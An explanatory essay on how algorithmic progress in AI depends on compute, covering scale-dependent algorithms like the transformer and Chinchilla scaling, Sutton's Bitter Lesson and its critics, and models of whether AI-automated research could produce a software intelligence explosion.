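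Multiplying such factors overstates the total. Based on the separate results, reversing four of the changes at once should have caused a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the team measured a 1.33-fold loss, or 2.7-fold when it compared the runs differently. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

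Together, the experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team then searched the literature for changes that were hard to test on small networks, such as mixtures of experts, and found that these accounted for less than another tenfold gain. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

### How an LSTM and a transformer read

The missing factor led the team to compare the transformer with the network it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory. At each token, learned controls called gates set how much of the memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. Information from the first word of a long passage can affect how the network processes the last word only if it stays in the memory through every update in between.

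A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation, called attention, lets the last token draw directly on the first, but the number of comparisons grows as the square of the passage's length. A passage of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 100 times as many.

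During training, a transformer can also work on all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM must finish one token before it starts the next. A transformer can therefore use thousands of small processor cores in parallel. The MIT comparison counts only FLOP, so it leaves this advantage out.

### A gain that grows with compute

Suppose the loss above the unavoidable minimum E falls as a power of compute, but faster for the new algorithm than for the old one:

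old: L − E = a × C^(−α)

new: L − E = b × C^(−β), with β larger than α

Let C₀ be the compute at which the two do equally well. If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C₀ × (C/C₀)^(α/β). Dividing C by this amount gives the efficiency gain:

gain = (C/C₀)^k, where k = 1 − α/β

If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, k is 0.2. The gain is then 1 at the reference compute, about 4 at a thousand times as much, and about 63 at a billion times as much. If α and β are equal, k is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute, either because k is above zero or in some other way.

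Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, which makes k about 0.28. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so updating those components barely changed the slope. Adam also barely changed it. Nearly all the scale dependence in these experiments came from switching from the LSTM to the transformer.

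The team found a second scale-dependent change by calculation. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) for a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Kaplan's group erred partly because it used small models and did not count all of their parameters.

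For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the formulas in the MIT paper give a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and one of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's rule can match the loss of the Kaplan run with about a seventh of the compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules do almost equally well.

The table applies the paper's fitted formulas to four amounts of compute.

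| Compute used by the older method, in FLOP | Gain from LSTM to transformer | Gain from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 50 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 340 | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 650 | 7.3 |

At the scale of leading models in 2023, the switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Together they multiply to roughly 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained in Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Better data, which the team didn't test, may explain some of that gap. The version accepted for the ICML conference in 2026 accounted for a factor of 6,930, before the team revised its figures.

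### The same models, two rates of progress

Because of scale dependence, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline. A company might switch to a new algorithm with k = 0.2, then quadruple its compute every year and invent nothing more. Its efficiency would rise 32 percent a year (a factor of 4^0.2) relative to the old algorithm but stay constant relative to the new one.

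In the earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with ever more compute, to LSTMs and ordinary transformers. The efficiency of the mixture-of-experts models grew by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stayed at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Efficiency gains over an old algorithm can therefore continue for as long as someone keeps buying processors, so they are not evidence that researchers are still having good ideas.

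Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much progress would have remained without the extra processors. By the paper's earlier figures, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, but 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress after that switch would have looked very slow.

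Byrnes drew a similar conclusion in February 2026. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, have yielded less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. He first guessed a factor of three to five, but raised the figure after readers objected. His estimate excludes better data, reasoning training and methods for handling long texts, all of which he considers important.

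One of those readers listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the MIT team hadn't tested, including Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters that the reader credited with a twofold improvement by itself. Gundlach answered that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 because its purpose is to explain an estimate for those years. That is a fair defense, but it means Byrnes can't use the paper to show that progress stayed slow after mid-2023.

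Another reader doubted that Ho and colleagues' equation had confused scale with time. The data include many models of different sizes from each year after 2018, so if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the equation should have shown no progress. This argument works in principle, but most of the largest models are also among the latest.

### Tests on two sizes of model

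Before the MIT paper appeared, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues in Chicago had proposed a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, until compute is high. They class the transformer and mixtures of experts as compute-dependent, with estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixtures of experts. The compute-independent improvements they studied each gave a gain of less than two times.

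They then tested some of the smaller improvements with nanoGPT, a simple public program for training models like GPT-2. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Change | Predicted type | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
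| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which shares keys and values to save memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one, as the group had predicted. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by nearly half when the model only doubled in size, so "independent" seems to be the wrong word. There is also a problem with the larger model's figures, because both dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which under the group's own definition should give a gain of at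 least 1. These tests suggest to me that gains change with size, but I would not rely on the exact numbers.

A count of FLOP doesn't capture the time that FlashAttention saves. FlashAttention does the same attention calculation in blocks, so the chip spends less time moving data to and from slow memory. Measured by step count, its gain was between 1.00 and 1.06, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

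### How far can small experiments be trusted?

The MIT team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. Its LSTM runs stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the team extended the lines about five orders of magnitude further to reach the leading models of 2023. A small error in the slope becomes very large over that distance. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A gain of 35,860 would more than explain the 22,000, but a gain of 485 would leave a factor of 45 unexplained.

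The lines may also bend, since *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that loss falls steeply with compute in small runs and more gradually in large ones. The LSTM may have been at a disadvantage too, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The team improved its LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout. On the other hand, all the networks read passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages would probably have helped the transformer, which doesn't have to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory.

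Other results vary by method. The MIT team credited mixtures of experts with a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. They disagree on its size, with one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests, among other things, growing a trained small model into a larger one instead of training the larger one from scratch. The best version's advantage increased with scale and reached 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), by contrast, several design changes reduced the loss by less as compute grew, though they still made large runs more stable.

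Anson Ho, whose own estimate the MIT paper had challenged, largely accepted its argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) but called the extrapolation heroic. He also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent designs can't easily explain that, and he thought better data could. The experiments are strong evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least over the range they cover, but much weaker evidence for any particular number at 10²³ FLOP.

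### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide the clearest recent case of a method that needed large machines. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024, after the period the MIT team studied. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

This method gives compute two new uses. During training, processors generate and check many attempts at each problem. Afterward, the model can use more compute on a hard question by writing a longer chain of steps. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, although each answer also costs more to produce.

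Reasoning training has little to work with if the model almost never succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in a million attempts has less than a 0.01 percent chance. A larger pretrained model succeeds more often from the start, so pretraining compute helps determine whether reasoning training works at all. Ho thinks such training would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then.

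Nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute. Forethought expects the gain to depend strongly on scale, because small models reach a lower ceiling, but says the evidence isn't conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from about the time reasoning models arrived. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models appeared.

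### Gains that need both

The formula for a scale-dependent algorithm shows why some of the credit can't be divided between algorithms and compute. With k = 0.2 again, a developer running the old algorithm at the reference compute gains nothing by switching to the new one. Using a thousand times as much compute with the old algorithm raises effective compute a thousandfold, and making both changes raises it about 5,600-fold. Statistics usually count the extra factor of 5.6 as algorithmic progress, but a developer who had the new algorithm without the extra processors would have gotten none of it.

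Processors also help researchers find out which ideas are good. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Chinchilla's rule and Kaplan's give losses too close to tell apart. Byrnes suggests that Kaplan's rule wasn't corrected until 2022 because the correction made little difference before then, and because finding it required many expensive training runs. Josephson argues more generally, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article on the Chicago study, that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. There are also many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

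Extra processors also add little without an algorithm that can use them. By the MIT team's formulas, an LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP would do no better than a transformer trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁰, so more than 99 percent of the compute would be wasted. Patel and Han found only a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency from newer model designs in their small experiments, but they argue that the designs are valuable mainly because they can make use of extra processors. In large networks, the training signal can grow out of control or fade away as it passes back through the layers, and memory can run out. Much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these failures, and its benefits don't show up in tests too small for the failures to occur.

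Researchers may also have found scale-dependent algorithms because those were the ones they needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers who expected their compute to keep growing had good reason to look for methods that would benefit from that growth. If their supply of processors had been fixed, they might have put the same effort into making better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories do now.

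## Do general methods and large computers always win?

The transformer's lead over older networks grows with compute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, saw a similar pattern across AI. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

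### Sutton's argument

Sutton begins with the exponentially falling cost of computation. During a single project, researchers can treat the power of their computers as fixed, so they improve a program by building in what people know about the problem. Not long afterward, far more computing power becomes available, but only some methods can use it. The two Sutton names are search, which tries many possibilities, and learning. A program could in principle combine these methods with human expertise, but he thinks the two approaches usually interfere with each other. Researchers have limited time and become attached to one approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that keep it from benefiting from more computation.

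He gives four examples. In chess, Deep Blue won by deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, statistical systems that did much more computation beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen. Deep Blue is an imperfect example of a general method, since it relied on special chess chips.

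Cheaper computing doesn't favor general methods by itself, because hand-built programs also run faster on new computers. General methods have to gain more from the added compute. Suppose a hand-built program needs a tenth as much compute as a learning program for the same result. If the learning program's relative efficiency stays constant, it never catches up. If that efficiency grows as the 0.2 power of compute, the learning program catches up once compute has grown 100,000-fold, because 100,000^0.2 is 10. That takes about 17 years if compute doubles every year.

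Sutton ranks algorithms by how well they use compute, which doesn't support the claim that compute alone is enough. In speech recognition, by Sutton's account, more computation helped only once researchers had found a good way to use it. Generality isn't enough either. K-means, a very general learning method, still did badly at detecting faces when run on Google's thousand machines.

The lesson is hard to refute, because Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help at first and sets no date by which general methods should win. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two studies that tried to test it. One covered 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles, though this may mostly reflect what researchers chose to work on. The other, a more direct test, found that general techniques for stabilizing a network's training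 helped reinforcement learning significantly more than techniques designed for it.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered a week later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people were still putting their knowledge into AI systems, only in different places. Convolutional networks work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network's layout, plan its training and label its examples. Even then, the networks lacked things that people rely on. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thought no person would make that mistake, because people know stop signs are red and can recognize red in any light.

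Sutton had already acknowledged convolution in his essay, and systems had much less built-in knowledge than before. One of Brooks's readers suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly meets this standard, since moving a cat to the corner of a picture doesn't change what it is. A hand-picked list of features is more likely to leave out something important.

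The objection about labels is harder to answer. ImageNet needed paid workers to label millions of pictures, and Brooks counted this as another way of building in knowledge. Language models need far fewer labels, but they learn from text that people wrote.

Brooks also objected to the money and energy that large-scale computing required. He reported that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to 20. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019. He was right that universities would be unable to afford the largest training runs, but the runs kept growing as companies designed chips for neural networks and bought far more of them.

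This growth depends heavily on spending, whereas Sutton's argument depends on falling costs. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI doubts one economic model's result that $25 trillion should be invested in AI immediately. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster alone cost nearly $10 billion, and investors don't know what return to expect from something much larger.

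Brooks concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. This is sensible advice, though he offers no way to compare a year of an engineer's thought with a gigawatt-hour of electricity. It also does not refute Sutton's main historical claim, since a method that requires ingenuity can still succeed because it uses compute well.

### The hardware lottery

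Brooks's last objection was that makers of special-purpose chips have to commit to a particular kind of network. Sara Hooker, then at Google, made a broader argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Suppose method A needs 10¹⁸ operations, nearly all of them for multiplying large tables of numbers, while method B needs a tenth as many but in an irregular order. On an ordinary processor that does 10¹¹ operations a second in any order, A takes 116 days and B takes 12. A GPU might run A at 5 × 10¹³ operations a second but B at only 10¹², so A would take less than six hours and B would take 28. A researcher with a GPU would probably abandon B even though it needs less computation.

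Hooker's main historical example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation by 1963 and used it to train convolutional networks by 1989, but deep networks took about three decades to become widely accepted. She mostly blames ordinary processors, which have limited memory bandwidth and multiply matrices slowly. The Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation computers were parallel, but their designers built them for logic and symbolic processing. Graphics chips from the video game industry eventually made deep networks practical.

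Neural networks needed more computation as well as a different kind of machine. A better-suited chip would have helped them succeed sooner, but probably not three decades sooner. A full CM-2 running at its advertised speed would have needed about six years to train AlexNet, if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

Hooker worried that specialized chips would make the problem worse. She cited two engineers who tried to train capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to better track how an object's parts fit together. The networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Developing a chip took two to three years and typically cost $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers designed for methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chips optimized for transformers could discourage work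 on text diffusion, which typically refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

If Hooker is right, the methods that win in Sutton's account may only be the ones that make the best use of the chips people happen to have. Luck alone doesn't explain the transformer's success, because its lead over the LSTM grew even when the MIT team counted only operations. But researchers might have spent much less time tuning the transformer if it had run badly on GPUs. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

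### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Four years later, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether Sutton was right. She agreed that adding compute had been the least risky way to improve a model, and noted that it suits companies that plan by the quarter. But she argued that better data and training methods increasingly made up for smaller size. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Another small model, Aya 23 8B, outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

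These comparisons exaggerate the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but because it was trained on fewer tokens, it used only about five times as much training compute. Llama's developers still got much more out of each operation, so Hooker's point holds in a weaker form.

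*On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's pretraining loss, and that many abilities improve irregularly as models grow. It also credits techniques that need little extra training compute, including distillation, though for distillation this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect models with small budgets to approach the best ones, because each increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as the −0.1 power of compute. If a small developer is 1.0 above the floor, a rival with ten times the compute is 0.79 above it, a lead of 0.21. After both increase their compute a thousandfold, the lead is only about 0.1. Even a rival with unlimited compute can't get below the floor, so its lead can't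 exceed the small developer's distance from the floor.

But a small difference in loss can matter a great deal. GPT-4 and the OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics differed in loss by only about 0.15. So the gap in what models can do may not shrink along with the gap in loss.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that by February 2026 Hooker had co-founded Adaption Labs and raised $50 million to build smaller models that adapt as people use them. She told Kahn that most laboratories wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year because of "saturation in the architecture". She had a financial interest in that forecast. It was also badly timed, because METR dates the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026.

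Her forecast about size may still be right, because OpenAI didn't publish the size of its models. She also still saw value in compute, but argued that it brings a much better return when used while answering than when used for pretraining. One of her company's ideas is to keep the main model's parameters unchanged and choose among small add-on models for each question. This disagreement is about where to use processors, and Sutton's argument allows for it.

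### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton doubts that his essay justifies ever larger language models, though many people have used it that way. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said such models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Brooks had made a similar point about labels. Sutton expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models, because human text will run out while these systems can keep gaining experience. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, in which methods that rely on human knowledge are overtaken.

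Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterward. He argued that human text would give the model enough ability to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes. Sutton replied that people could always have started with human knowledge, but that doing so had always turned out badly in practice because they got locked into it.

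AlphaGo doesn't fit that answer very well. DeepMind first trained it on human games but dropped them for AlphaZero, so starting with human knowledge did not stop the company from later doing without it. Patel later made a similar forecast for language models on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects them to reach artificial general intelligence and then build successors that work the way Sutton imagines.

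The results of 2026 favor Patel so far. The leading models still train first on human text and then by reinforcement learning, and they now produce new mathematics. Sutton had made an exception for mathematics, which he compared to planning because a program can work out the consequences without observing the world, so success there doesn't refute him. But no general system that learns from experience alone has come close to matching language models. Sutton also told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

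### An age of research?

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, made a different case in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that November. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and compute. But pretraining data is finite, and he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

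Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student who practices for 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, which suggested to him that people learn in a better way that researchers have yet to find.

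Sutskever argued that finding it doesn't have to take the largest computers, since the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64 GPUs each. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Like Hooker, he had a stake in the argument, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals.

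Headlines about the end of scaling overstated Ilya Sutskever's view. Within days, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

Those who expect scaling to continue can point out that loss has fallen predictably as compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, and that developers can scale something else when one resource runs short. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how the industry moved from scaling parameters to scaling data, then to scaling reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering. This flexibility helps developers, but it makes "scaling works" a vaguer claim. The well-measured laws relate model size and the amount of data to pretraining loss, and Sutskever said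 he wouldn't call the growth of reinforcement learning "scaling".

OpenAI's loss fell faster during 2026, which is strong evidence against the view that pretraining was finished. This is compatible with Sutskever's clarified view, and he had acknowledged that a new recipe might get more out of pretraining. Anthropic's results fit his emphasis on research better, because most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each used less than a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4.

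His doubt about a hundredfold increase has not been tested. A hundred times Grok 4's training compute would be about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 15 times what Epoch AI thinks a one-gigawatt data center could perform in a single training run.

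## Can better algorithms be found without more processors?

In 1998, Moravec and Hanson discussed trading researchers for better computers. In Moravec's model, the hardware for human-level AI would arrive three years sooner if 125 of 1,000 researchers kept their jobs, and six years sooner if only ten did. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries.

Moravec had first tried a rougher calculation. He calculated that giving the computers from 99 percent of AI laboratories to the other 1 percent would have given each of those laboratories a hundred times the computing power, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, 1 percent of the researchers with a tenth of the money would still have made faster progress.

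To complete the model, Hanson wanted to know how many trials the work would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He would have preferred a production function that covered both researchers and machines. He added that if researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop work immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec expected companies to find the "optimum trade-off between faster typewriters and more monkeys".

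### The function as people write it now

AI companies now make this trade-off with billions of dollars. The computers in question are their research compute, which is what they spend on experiments, as distinct from the final training run or serving users. One common formula for the speed of software progress is

progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor, which includes work done by AI, and research compute both start at 1. Quadrupling labor alone multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling research compute alone multiplies it by about 1.9, and quadrupling both multiplies it by 4.

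The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses one of Anthropic's Claude models and sets a test for fourfold labor. Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI exactly as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without AI and without burning out. This is a much stricter test than producing four times as much code.

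In this formula, extra labor always helps, though less and less. Another possibility is that the scarcer input sets the limit:

progress = the smaller of labor and research compute

Quadrupling labor then adds nothing, because there are no free processors to test the new ideas on. Quadrupling both labor and compute still quadruples output. The two formulas agree whenever labor and compute grow together, as they mostly have at AI companies, so the historical record is a poor guide to what happens when only one grows.

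Economists treat these as special cases of one formula, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other:

progress = (a × Lˢ + (1 − a) × Cˢ)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

L is labor, C is research compute and a is the weight on labor. The table shows how much the choice of σ matters. The rows for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 weight labor and compute equally.

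| σ | Progress with 4 times the labor | Progress with 100 times the labor | Progress with 4 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the scarcer input sets the limit) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 2.1 | 12.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 | 4 |

The last three rows are fairly close with fourfold labor, but not with a hundredfold. When σ is below 1, adding labor cannot raise the result above a ceiling, which is 2 in the 0.5 row. A company that suddenly had a hundred times as many capable AI researchers would therefore care a great deal about σ, even if it could hardly have noticed the difference before.

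### An estimate that points both ways

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should shift its spending toward chips when they get cheaper relative to salaries. The size of that shift gives an estimate of σ.

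The baseline version counts compute in the ordinary way. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers and the companies bought far more of it, so the estimated elasticity of substitution is above 1. Labor and compute therefore look like substitutes, and a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

The other version counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of a leading model. Each of these experiments became more expensive, even as the price of a single operation fell, because leading models grew so fast. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people, so the estimate falls below 1 and compute becomes a bottleneck.

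The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They often can for a better activation function, but may not be able to for a scale-dependent algorithm such as Chinchilla's rule, whose advantage over Kaplan's did not show at 10¹⁹ FLOP. That favors the second version for the discoveries that have mattered most. But researchers can extrapolate from a series of small runs, as DeepMind did to find Chinchilla's rule, so they don't need a full-size experiment for every idea. The data cover only four companies, so neither estimate is very reliable.

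### When would progress sustain itself?

The question matters most in a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. If AI systems can do all of the research, an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run them lets the same chips run twice as many, and these can search for the next improvement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes how several years of progress might fit into one. It also explains that the loop might fail if new algorithms get harder to find or if finding them takes more compute.

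Many models reduce the first of these problems to one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Doubling all the research ever done quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only about 41 percent if r is 0.5. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months, and research output is proportional to the number of AI researchers. With r at 2, the next three doublings take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. With r at 1, each takes six months. With r at 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress slows instead of exploding.

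When r is 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. No real system could do that, so the model can describe only the start of such a process.

This version leaves out experiments. If research compute stays fixed and Greenblatt's exponents are right, doubling the AI workforce raises research output only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For the doublings to speed up, r has to exceed 1/0.55, about 1.8, instead of 1. If the scarcer input limits output, no value of r is high enough. Better algorithms could relax both conditions by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but this helps less if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models and those models keep using all the available compute.

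In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published by the research institute GovAI, economist Karthik Tadepalli uses a more detailed model that divides AI research into tasks. In this model, AI can speed up research in two ways. More capable systems can take over a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient systems can do more work on the tasks they already have, using the same chips. An intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

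Amdahl's law for parallel computers illustrates one limit on how much AI can speed up research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and everything else has to wait for them, even infinitely efficient AI can make research only ten times faster. If AI can instead do every task but never gets more efficient, a fixed stock of chips produces the same amount of research every year while the discoveries get harder.

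Tadepalli set both rates from recent data and ran the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. Capability was probably improving fast enough for one, but efficiency was on a "knife-edge". The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other quantities combined. Published estimates of that rate range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, so the 49 percent mostly reflects how little anyone knows about it, rather than a long record of similar cases.

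### How much does scale dependence weaken the case?

Scale-dependent algorithms could make r look higher than it would be during a software intelligence explosion. The measured gains from these algorithms grow when a company buys more processors, but the stock of processors would by definition be fixed during the explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the correction is small because of how companies probably measure their progress.

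He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. To imitate an explosion, it should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

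When measurements are closer together, compute grows less between them, so the correction is smaller. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, and asks them to publish the figures.

Even so, a small correction could decide the question. Since r compares growth rates, the right comparison is between logarithms, and log 2.5 is about a quarter less than log 3.3. With Davidson's numbers, the correction would lower r from 1.2, which is above the simplest threshold, to about 0.9, which is below it. His argument also doesn't help with estimates drawn from a decade of published models. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the years that Ho and colleagues studied, so any scale-dependent algorithm from early in that period had a long time to gain from extra processors.

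### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

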